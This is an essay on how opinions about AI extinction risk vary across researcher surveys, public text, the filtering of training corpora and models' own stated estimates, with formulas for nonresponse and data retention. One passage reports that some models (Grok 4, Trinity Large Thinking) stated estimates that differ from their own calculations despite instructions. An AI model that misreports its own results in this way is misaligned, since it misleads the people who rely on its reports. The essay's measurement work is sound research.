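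Such people appear in the podcast. Koçak and colleagues contrast Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who argued there that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that permanently controlling superintelligent AI is effectively impossible. The three estimates above give little idea of how wide this range is.

The largest collection of text focuses less on famous individuals. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million Twitter posts from verified accounts. They grouped words that occur in similar contexts into topics and discussed these with AI professionals in 57 interviews. They identified three main debates: how developers should build AI, whether it is a tool or more like a mind, and how people should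 use it, including whether to slow or speed up its development.

Editors decided what the newspapers printed, and account holders decided what to post, but for most of the period Twitter chose which accounts to verify and favoured prominent people and organisations. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that neither the newspaper writers nor the verified users represent the population. When they repeated the analysis with unverified accounts, they found similar topics with more noise. This suggests that prominent and ordinary users discuss much the same subjects, but it does not show that they hold the same opinions.

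The study also doesn't show how many authors were alarmed, because a topic such as slowing AI down includes posts by people who oppose doing so. Its search terms were broad enough to pick up articles about "big data" and self-driving cars. The posts end in April 2023, weeks after a widely publicised open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so they miss most of the debate that followed.

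### Whether public text is more alarmed than the public

Some evidence, however, suggests that prominent people are more optimistic about AI than the public. Members of the public mentioned job losses more than any other fear, while guests on the podcast were optimistic about jobs nearly twice as often as pessimistic. Moreira and colleagues found that the people on *Time*'s list described more benefits from AI than the public did, and in more detail. Podcast guests and people on magazine lists are often researchers or executives, and the British comparison suggests that researchers, at least, are more hopeful than the public.

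On extinction, the podcast study and the poll measure different things, so the podcast's 51% of pessimistic conclusions and the 73% of Americans who are concerned do not show that the podcast is calmer than the public. Someone who is concerned about extinction but concludes that engineers will probably prevent it would count as concerned in the poll and could well count as an optimist in the podcast study.

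Public text could express less alarm about AI than the public feels and still express more than AI researchers feel. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI may write most of what researchers publish on the subject. If so, the 2023 survey suggests that a typical estimate in that text would be about 9%, while the median for all researchers would be near 5%. Nobody has shown that they do write most of it, although it would be surprising if they didn't.

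### Whether it is more divided

The rival claim is that public text exaggerates both sides and leaves out the middle. The podcast fits this well, since only 8% of its conclusions about existential risk were neutral. Koçak and colleagues call it the most polarised topic in their collection. They also paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and checked whether one person could hold both. For existential risk, 82% of the pairs were incompatible, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. The speakers mostly disagreed about what AI will do and what would cause a catastrophe, and seldom about whether extinction would be bad.

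Intermediate views are much more common in the surveys than in public text. About half of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave the worst outcome a chance of at least 5% but less than 25%. When asked what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 5% chose "much slower", 16% chose "much faster", and the other 80% or so chose the current speed or somewhat slower or faster. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025). It classed 41% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21% of the public.

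These middling answers don't exactly match the podcast's neutral label. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 8% and thinks the problem is solvable might sound optimistic in one interview and pessimistic in another, depending on what the host asked. Conversation pushes people towards definite conclusions, whereas a survey lets them divide 100% probability among five outcomes. A host who wants a debate will also invite people who disagree.

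The claim that public text is more divided therefore has better support than the claim that it is more alarmed, but most of that support comes from a single podcast. A stronger test would label the thousands of written answers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues using the procedure that Koçak and colleagues used on the podcast, and check whether the neutral share is still as low as 8%.

### Who answers the surveys

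All of these comparisons treat surveys as the better guide to what people think, but people also choose whether to answer surveys. The resulting error, called nonresponse bias, could in principle be very large. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and 47% of the respondents who answered the broadest extinction question gave a probability of 10% or more. The true share among all the researchers contacted could be anywhere from 7%, if every nonrespondent would have given less than 10%, to 92%, if every nonrespondent would have given 10% or more.

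The truth is unlikely to be near either extreme. Let a be the share of respondents who gave 10% or more, p the share of all the contacted researchers who would have done so, and r how many times as likely those researchers were to respond as the rest. Then

p / (1 − p) = (1 / r) · a / (1 − a).

With a surveyed share (a) of 47%, the true share (p) would be 31% if the more worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, and 64% if they were half as likely. The true share would be as low as 10% only if they were about eight times as likely to respond. A moderate bias could thus change the headline figure a good deal, but only an extreme one would make such estimates rare.

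Nobody can observe r directly, because the people who didn't respond gave no estimates. Grace and colleagues instead looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, which fits Margaret Mitchell's suspicion that busy researchers ignore such invitations.

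These imbalances matter only if the missing groups hold different opinions, and for the most part they don't seem to. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave the worst long-run outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were about a tenth of either group. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median (10%), so a fuller response from Asia might have raised the overall estimate slightly.

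A more serious worry is that the survey attracted people who were already preoccupied with the dangers of AI. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Just 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since nobody knows the figure for people who didn't respond. Stronger evidence is that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, because an excess of preoccupied respondents can't explain their answers.

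Still, the invitation emails included some of the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys in the series. Someone who knew that AI Impacts studies extreme risks could have taken the survey or declined for that reason, and a comparison of job types and citation counts would not detect this self-selection.

The survey with the 3% result is more exposed to the same problem. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3% of those invited, and the final analysis used 4,260 responses. The survey offered no payment, so interest in the subject probably mattered more in who took part. This could have raised the share who named existential risk if people with that worry were keen to respond, or lowered it if people with other complaints about AI were keener.

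The samples of the public are also partly self-selected. Moreira and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in paid studies. They matched their participants to the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, but people who sign up for online studies may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and politics.

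Surveys have one advantage over public text even when few people respond. The organisers know whom they invited, so they can count the people who didn't respond and find out something about them. Nobody can run the same checks on the web, because there is no list of the people who could have written about AI but didn't.

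## How web pages become training text

Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents for the web portion of Olmo 3's corpus and trained on 3.15 billion, about one in eighty. Discarding so much text changes the balance of opinion only if some opinions are kept more often than others. None of the steps they describe depends on what a document says about AI, but several depend on its publisher, length or style, all of which may be related to opinion.

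### Crawling and opt-outs

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Developers then extract the text from these pages. A long essay on an open blog is easy to collect, while a video without a transcript contributes little more than its title and description, however many people watched it. Crawlers mostly can't collect posts that require a login or articles behind a paywall.

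Site owners can also turn crawlers away, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. In September 2025, they fetched the robots.txt files of the million websites that Chrome users visit most, and they used Common Crawl's archived copies to go back to 2023. Of the million sites, 10.6% completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and 9.5% completely blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% completely blocked GPTBot.

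For 3,668 news outlets, they added ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses the political leaning and accuracy of news sources.

| News outlets | Share that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| All rated outlets | 34.2% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

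They also scored about 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared links to them on Twitter. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly Democratic sites and 7.0% of strongly Republican ones. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, balanced and partisan sites had blocked Common Crawl at nearly the same rate (2.6% and 3.0%).

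Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then looked at FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl made for training language models. The share of its text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Blocking could have caused this, though they don't claim it did. If partisan and balanced sites had dropped out at the GPTBot rates above, and the missing sites had been of average size, the share would have risen to about 30%. The size of the shift is less clear, because their discussion section reports growth of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing ones from pre-2023 to post-2023 text.

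The loss of reputable news may matter more than the loss of politically centrist sites, which aren't necessarily moderate about AI. Reputable outlets report surveys of researchers and the public, where intermediate estimates are common. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75% of the publishers studied had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

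Some of this news comes back through licensing deals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list the *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde* among the papers that admit OpenAI's crawlers but block others, so two companies' corpora may contain different news about AI. Older articles also remain in the archives. In FineWeb's educational subset, more than 20% of the text from pre-2024 crawls came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl from the same pages by August 2025. A corpus may therefore include a newspaper's 2021 column on AI but lack its 2025 columns.

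In October 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft pledged to support a common robots.txt signal against AI training, as Moon (2026) reported in *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*. According to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*, the signal governs how companies use a page, not whether crawlers can fetch it, so Common Crawl could still hold pages that these four companies have promised not to train on.

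### Critics who remove their own writing

People who are hostile to AI have a reason to block AI crawlers from their websites. If many critics do this and enthusiasts don't, criticism of AI will make up a smaller share of later training corpora than of the web.

Many critics of AI want to interfere with training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or reported taking. In communities devoted to the dispute over AI, 55.8% of the actions targeted crawling or training data. Most of those involved altering images so that models learn less from them, which leaves the critics' written opinions in place. Reddit users also can't set the site's robots.txt, so critics' posts are included or excluded along with everyone else's. People who are angry about AI-generated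 art don't necessarily expect AI to cause extinction, and those who do expect it may want models to be trained on their arguments.

Often the writer didn't choose the block. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Only 0.70% to 3.82% of each country's sites opted out of AI training, and the default settings of website platforms and hosting companies produced between 15% and 78% of those opt-outs. The opt-out signal appears on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites if the platform sets it by default, but on at most 2.1% if owners have to switch it on. Two bloggers with the same opinion of AI can therefore send different signals because they use different software.

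Blocking is more common in other samples. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, puts it at 17% of the sites that use Cloudflare, a large network and security provider. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from the news industry standards body IPTC, puts it at 41.3% of the sites it checks, counting only blocks on Common Crawl's crawler. Researchers who draw their samples from Common Crawl will miss many of these sites. Lawenda compared Common Crawl's list of Slovak sites with a random sample from the national registry and found that the list missed about a third of the opt-outs, because a site that blocks the crawler rarely gets onto the list.

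### Which writing passes the filters

Ettinger and colleagues next removed spam, adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English. This cut the 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The filters would probably remove a one-line post about AI on its own page, but the same line could survive in a long forum thread because the filters apply to whole pages.

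Most developers then score documents for quality. Early filters compared web pages with Wikipedia, books and newswire. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a replica of GPT-3's filter on American high school newspapers and found that newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. *AboutMe* (2024) compared ten quality and language filters using website authors' descriptions of themselves. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) concluded from this line of work that a quality filter implies a judgment about values.

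Newer filters select text that explains things. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced a classifier, trained on a language model's ratings, that scores pages for educational value. Another widely used filter, DCLM-fasttext, selects text that resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. The examples of good text for Olmo 3's filter were also largely chatbot conversations, along with answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

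*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats and compared their proportions before and after applying the educational and GPT-4-based filters. Both filters increased the shares of academic writing, question-and-answer forums, tutorials and encyclopedia-style articles, and of politics, health, science and history. The GPT-4-based filter kept far more comment sections and creative writing than the educational filter, which also cut text on business and entertainment.

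Explainers and papers about AI risk would thus gain share under either filter. Short stories about robot uprisings and arguments in comment sections would do better under the GPT-4-based filter than under the educational one, which would reduce the share of business news about AI. The effect on long essays is harder to predict, because a patient argument resembles a chatbot's answer much more than a rant does.

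Zhang and colleagues found that filters of this kind select documents for their form and do not check whether the content is correct. A calm, well-organised essay that predicts extinction should therefore score about as well as one that dismisses it, while panicked or sneering posts on either side could fail. The filters would favour moderate views if moderates write more carefully than people with extreme views, and extreme views if the people who hold them write the best essays.

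### Copies and repeats

Web archives contain many copies of the same page. Removing exact duplicates cut Olmo 3's web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion. Ettinger and colleagues then deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (about 80 English words), keeping at least one copy of each.

Removing duplicates reduces the influence of syndicated news and viral essays, but not that of prolific writers or short quotations. If hundreds of papers reprinted a news agency's story about AI, roughly one copy would remain. Forty different blog posts by the same person would all remain, and so would hundreds of differently worded articles quoting a famous researcher's one-sentence estimate of the chance of doom.

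Removing duplicates also erases a rough measure of how many people thought a text worth passing on. Developers later repeat some documents deliberately, but they choose them by quality score. Olmo 3's developers dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of web text and repeated the highest-scoring text up to seven times. They chose how much of each topic to include by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge. The chosen mixture had a much larger share of text on science, technology and software than the web does. This probably raised the share of text about AI, though the tests had nothing to do with opinions about AI.

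The whole mix shows how unevenly sources can count.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used in training | Used ÷ available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Scientific preprints with LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
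| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

A preprint about AI risk counted more than four times as much per word as an average web page that had reached this point. But the preprint collection ended in April 2023 and the Wikipedia copy in March 2023, so both missed most of the debate that followed ChatGPT's release. Midtraining can give the same kinds of text extra weight again. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers an earlier model in the family, describes adding academic papers, encyclopedic text and answers from the Stack Exchange forums at that stage.

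### Adding retention to the formula

The earlier formula gave each group's share of the text on the web. For its share of a corpus, add a retention factor c_k, the average number of times a model trains on each piece of text from group k. Removed text counts as 0, and repeated text can count as more than 1. Then

corpus share_k = (p_k · s_k · v_k · c_k) / Σ_j (p_j · s_j · v_j · c_j).

Suppose that, in the invented example, 60% of the alarmed group's text survives and 30% of everyone else's, and that developers repeat nothing.

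| Group (invented) | Share of people | Share of text on the web | Retention factor | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed (estimate 40%) | 15% | 46% | 0.6 | 63% |
| Dismissive (estimate 0%) | 10% | 31% | 0.3 | 21% |
| Moderate (estimate 8%) | 75% | 23% | 0.3 | 16% |

The mean estimate rises from 12% among people to 20% in the web text and about 27% in the corpus. The median is 8% among people and in the web text, but 40% in the corpus, because alarmed people wrote more than half of it. The median would have reached 40% even if their text had survived only 17% more often than the rest.

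If the two retention rates were swapped, the mean would be about 14% and the median 8%, close to the figures for the people themselves. Filtering can therefore undo self-selection as well as add to it. Nobody seems to have measured c_k for opinions about AI. A researcher could do so with Olmo 3's published pipeline by labeling a few thousand crawled pages on AI risk by stance and counting how many of each kind the pipeline keeps.

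### Text written by earlier models

People post chatbots' answers on blogs, forums and company websites, where crawlers collect them. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that some machine-generated text has reached Common Crawl and FineWeb. Filters trained to recognise chatbot conversations may even keep a larger share of this text than of human writing.

A later model could thus learn about AI risk partly from an earlier model's answers. Let h be the mean estimate in human writing, m the share of the corpus's text on the subject that models wrote, and e_t the estimate that generation t of models states. Suppose that each new model would repeat the mean of its corpus, but post-training moves its answer by d. Then

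e_(t+1) = (1 − m) · h + m · e_t + d.

If d is zero, an unusual estimate from one generation fades, because only a fraction m of its deviation from h passes to the next. If every generation's post-training shifts answers by the same nonzero d, the shifts accumulate and the estimate settles at h + d / (1 − m). With h at 27%, m at 30% and post-training that lowers each answer by 10 points, the first generation's estimate would be 17%, the second's 14%, and later ones about 13%. Real models may not repeat the mean of their corpus, and the value of m for text about AI risk is unknown.

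### What developers disclose

Few companies disclose as much about their corpora as Olmo 3's developers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledge scraping the web for training data. According to *AboutMe*, developers sometimes explain how they choose and filter text too vaguely for others to replicate, or not at all. Developers gave more detail about some older models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that versions of Common Crawl made up over 80% of the training data for both GPT-3 and Meta's Llama.

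Outsiders can learn a little about the training data that companies don't disclose. Wettig and colleagues cite a method that infers the mix of data in a private corpus from the rules a model uses to split text into tokens. That might show how much of the corpus is code, but not how much of its writing about AI comes from people who are alarmed by it.

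## What models say about AI risk and how it is measured

Anyone can question a finished model, even if its training text is private. Researchers ask a model to estimate the probability of harm from AI, rate its agreement with statements about AI, or answer yes-or-no questions. They also score its open-ended answers and look for a leaning in its advice on other subjects. The same model can appear much more concerned about AI risk under one method than under another.

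### Asking for a probability

Kauk collected the largest set of stated probabilities by asking 241 models the broadest extinction question from the 2023 researcher survey, word for word. Each model had to give a probability with a 90% confidence range, pick the most likely cause from a list of four, and justify its answer in at most 150 words. Kauk sent the prompt on 6 November 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from no reasoning to the maximum. The 3,330 requests cost about $35.

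At their default settings, the models gave a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points among models and 23.0 among researchers. Averaging explains a little of this difference, because Kauk used the mean of five answers for each model but a single answer for each researcher. With single answers, the models' standard deviation would be roughly 5.8 points, about a quarter of the researchers'. The 241 models also come from only 33 developers and probably learned from much of the same text, so their answers are far from independent.

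More expensive models gave higher estimates of AI risk. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at an input price of $0.03 per million tokens to 13.2% at $16. Kauk uses price as a rough measure of capability, but expensive models may also differ from cheap ones in training text and post-training, and any of these three differences could raise the estimate.

Newer models did not give higher risk estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for later ones. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American models. Their odds were 1.25 times as high, which would turn an estimate of 10% into about 12%. This difference is uncertain because a joint test of all the regions was not significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.069).

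Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate but widened the range around it, mostly by raising the top. Compared with medium reasoning, the top of the range was 1.5 points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting.

When asked for the most likely cause if the disaster happened, the models named loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competition between companies or countries in 10%, accidents inside organisations in 1%, and malicious use in almost none. Malicious use was the most common main worry among the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, but those researchers could name harms far short of extinction. Kauk's categories also overlap. If a race between companies led one of them to release a system nobody could control, both competition and loss of control would be reasonable answers, but a model could choose only one.

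The models gave a valid answer to 96.7% of the 3,330 requests and refused at most about 1%. Most of the failures were technical. However, the prompt required a number in a fixed format, with no option to decline, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that a chatbot would volunteer a figure in conversation. Kauk also left out the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's message. A chatbot whose system prompt tells it to stay neutral on controversial subjects might answer the same question differently.

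### Repeatability

A model can give different numbers when it answers the same question twice, because it picks each word partly at random. Kauk reports a reliability of 0.54 for a single answer. In other words, 54% of the variation among single answers came from lasting differences between models (and between their reasoning settings), and the other 46% came from chance differences between runs. Averaging five runs keeps the lasting part and divides the chance part by five, so the reliability of the average is

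0.54 / (0.54 + 0.46 / 5) = 0.54 / 0.632 ≈ 0.85.

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and usually write it as

r_k = k · r_1 / (1 + (k − 1) · r_1),

where r_1 is the reliability of one answer and r_k that of the mean of k answers. With k = 5 it gives 2.70 / 3.16, again about 0.85, the figure Kauk reports.

If someone repeated the study with the same prompt, the models would come out in much the same order. But if a different prompt doubled every model's answer, the order and the reliability would stay the same while the median went from 10% to 20%.

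A new wording could also affect some models more than others. Imagine that 20 of the 54 points of lasting variation come from how particular models react to this particular wording. Only 34 points then reflect a model's general tendency to give high or low estimates, and the average of five runs measures that tendency with a reliability of 0.34 / 0.632, or about 0.54. Asking once under each of five wordings would cost the same and do better, because averaging would shrink the wording effect along with the chance variation:

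0.34 / (0.34 + 0.20 / 5 + 0.46 / 5) ≈ 0.72.

### Changing the question

Kauk used one English prompt and suggests varying the wording, language and context next. Some uncontrolled evidence on the effect of wording already exists on AI Roundtable, a website where the company Opper puts users' questions to panels of models. Opper put two questions about the chance of catastrophic, existential or suffering risks from advanced AI to 49 models each. One included an instruction to reason independently, and Opper summarised the answers as 10% to 20%. The other included instructions to build a mathematical model from first principles and to use no expert estimates at any stage.

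Smaller panels of models had to choose their estimates from a list. In Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity*, six models picked one of eight percentages after reading each other's arguments. In Opper's *What is your p(doom)*, five models chose a range for the chance that superintelligent AI would cause extinction or leave people with as little control over their future as pet cats have.

| Outcome in the question | Form of the answer | Models | Result |
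|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI (Kauk) | Any number | 241 | Median 10% |
| Catastrophic, existential or suffering risks from AI | Any number, from the model's own reasoning | 49 | 10–20% |
| The same | Any number, from a mathematical model without expert estimates | 49 | Median 21%, from 1% to 64% |
| AI ends humanity | 0, 3, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 99% | 6 | Five chose 10% |
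| Superintelligent AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | One of eight ranges | 5 | Three chose 26–50%, two 1–10% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 6 | Four chose 25% |

Some of these numbers should differ, since a catastrophe is more likely than extinction. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 chose 10% for AI ending humanity but 26–50% for extinction or disempowerment by superintelligent AI. They may have rated disempowerment as much more likely than extinction. They may also have answered as if superintelligent AI will exist because the question used the word "superintelligent", or the list of ranges may have biased their answers towards its middle.

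The answer options can also force a model's choice. A model that put the chance of AI ending humanity at 5%, the researchers' median for the broader outcome, would have had to choose 3% or 10%. Opper's poll about extinction from any cause had no option between 0% and 25%, and the four models that chose 25% argued that 0% was indefensible.

The request for a mathematical model did not make the answers more rigorous. Grok 4 multiplied its inputs to get 7.8% and reported 12%, while Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6% and reported 7%, although the prompt forbade changing the output afterwards. The lowest answer, 1% from GPT-5.5 pro, rests on an arithmetic error. Its own formula and inputs give

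1 − exp(−0.00001 · (e⁹ − 1) / 0.3) ≈ 24%.

Each model answered each of these questions only once, and the prompts differ in several ways at once, so the polls can't measure the effect of any single change. But they make it hard to treat 10% as the answer models give regardless of how people ask.

### Agreeing with statements

Attitude surveys often ask people to rate many items from 1 to 5 and then average the ratings. Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, gave seven models 39 such items about AGI, on subjects including excitement, trust, jobs, and the likelihood that AGI would come to dominate. The models averaged 3.77, where 5 is the most positive, and ranged from 3.32 for Google's Bard to 4.12 for GPT-4. Three groups totaling 337 people, many of them from Serbia, averaged 2.97.

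Bojić and colleagues suggest that the models' training text may have contained more positive than negative stories about technology, or that fine-tuning encouraged positive answers, but they tested neither explanation. They questioned the models around the end of 2023, and developers have since replaced those systems. A favourable average is also compatible with a high estimate of extinction risk, because a model can generate both predictions of great medical benefits from AGI and warnings that it might end badly.

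The averages were not very stable. When Bojić and colleagues repeated the questionnaire over three days, Bard's total changed by 12 points, or 0.31 per item, which is nearly as large as its lead over the human average (0.35). The biggest change was 0.41 per item, for a version of Llama 2.

The order of the answer options may affect a model's answers more than the day it is asked. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the mean answers of a small model, with 3.5 billion parameters, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, that would be 0.8 points, as large as the gap between the people and the models that Bojić and colleagues tested. Larger models may be steadier.

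Researchers can check for such effects easily. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that reverses the options, relabels them, or removes the middle answer or "don't know". Question order also matters, because a model's earlier answers can influence its later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that this influence varies between models, between post-training releases, and with the system prompt. Asking each question in a fresh conversation avoids the problem.

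Refusals are harder to handle in a long questionnaire than in a single question. If a model declines only the items on extinction, its average score reflects only its answers on other topics. Bojić and colleagues mention King's 2023 index, which counts how many political questions a chatbot avoids. Reporting a similar count next to the average would at least show readers how many answers are missing.

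### Yes-or-no tests

One set of yes-or-no questions, "believes-AIs-are-not-an-existential-threat-to-humanity", is directly about AI risk. It belongs to a collection that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), used tests from this collection to study steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity towards a chosen behaviour. The thesis supplies opposing instructions for the questions, one for each side. A score on such a set means little unless the researcher also reports the instructions that came before the questions.

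Language models wrote the tests in this collection, which can narrow what the tests cover. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* compared human-written and model-written questions about power-seeking and found that the two sets differed substantially in meaning and topic. People had trouble telling whether a human or a model had written an individual question, so reading a few would not reveal the difference. A model-written set about extinction could likewise repeat a few familiar arguments and leave out others that people find persuasive.

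The direction of the question also matters. The set asks about the belief that AI is *not* a threat, so "no" counts as alarm. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun (2025) gave five models thousands of questions about legal texts, first with two named options (such as "valid" or "void") and then as a yes-or-no question about the first option. In English, every model chose the second option more often when it was worded as "no". GPT-4o's rate of choosing it rose from 37% to 63%.

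The models Daniel Braun tested seem to have leaned against whatever option the question suggested. The counts fit this explanation better than Braun's own conclusion, which is that models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. If GPT-4o leaned towards "no", it should have accepted the first option more often when asked whether it *disagreed* with it than under the neutral wording. It accepted the option less often, 1,476 times compared with 2,129, and the other four models moved in the same direction. The wording also changed the answers in German and Polish, but with no consistent pattern across models, so an English result about AI risk may not carry over to other languages.

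On either explanation, a model will tend to look relaxed when the question is whether AI threatens humanity, and alarmed when the question is whether AI is harmless. Asking both corrects for this if the lean is equally strong each time. Let θ be the share of questions on which the model would side with "threat" if it had no lean, and b the size of the lean against "yes". Then

yes to "threat" = θ − b, and yes to "harmless" = 1 − θ − b,

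which gives

θ = ½ · (yes to "threat" + 1 − yes to "harmless").

If a model says yes to 40% of questions asking whether AI is a threat and 30% of questions asking whether it is harmless, θ is 55% and b is 15 points. A researcher would report that the model calls AI a threat 40% of the time using only the threat questions, or 70% using only the harmlessness questions.

The order in which the two answers are listed can also add error. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which used moral and arithmetic questions, found mostly small order effects in recent models. The exception was gpt-5-mini, which favoured the last-listed answer by up to 23.3 points in a yes-or-no format and the first-listed answer by up to 15.8 points when it restated its opinion in its own words. A correction based on one format would therefore make this model's results worse in the other.

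### Scoring free answers

Open-ended answers are closest to what users read, and they can contradict the same model's answers to closed questions. To save effort, some researchers look only at the answer option to which a model assigns the highest probability as its first token. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier work in which that option often did not match what the model wrote when it could answer at length.

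Someone then has to decide what stance each answer takes, and chatbots' answers about AI risk often include arguments on both sides. In reply to one of Opper's prompts, DeepSeek V3.2 listed four reasons for concern and three for reassurance before putting the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%. A scorer might label that answer balanced because it gives both sides, or alarmed because it puts the chance at one in ten or higher. The share of "alarmed" answers in such a study depends heavily on which rule the scorer follows.

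Researchers often use another model to score a model's answers. *Stance Drift* (2026), which examines how AI distorts the messages people send through it, had models identify the stance of a text by choosing from a list of answers. Reversing the list changed the main score only from 0.570 to 0.584, so option order need not be a serious problem for this kind of scoring.

The name attached to a text can affect how a model grades it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to grade a file of answers that all came from one model but carried the names of several. Every agent they tested gave higher marks to answers under the names of more capable models. The agents were grading quality rather than stance, but the same bias could affect stance scores. Hiding the names removes this risk.

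### Leanings in advice

A model's advice on other subjects can reveal a leaning that direct questions miss. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked lists of five subjects to study, careers to pursue, startups to found or investments to make. They worded each of their 20 questions five ways to reduce the effect of any one phrasing. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of subjects to study and startups to found, but in only 41% of the investment lists.

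Nobody can say how often a good adviser would recommend AI, so Trabelsi and colleagues also gave the models tasks with known answers. They used US government records of 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs, matched by occupation, state, industry and other details. The models overestimated the salaries of the AI jobs by 11.03% on average and those of the other jobs by 3.51%. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%, while the AI jobs in the records paid only 2.66% more than the matched jobs.

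A general enthusiasm for high technology could explain the salary result, but it explains the last experiment less well. In that experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university programmes had awarded, and they overestimated the number by about 28% more for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes.

These results concern AI as a field of work and study, and they don't conflict with a 10% risk of extinction. Both the enthusiasm and the fear could have come from text by writers who expect powerful AI. But Trabelsi and colleagues did not trace the leaning to any training text, and post-training could also have produced it.

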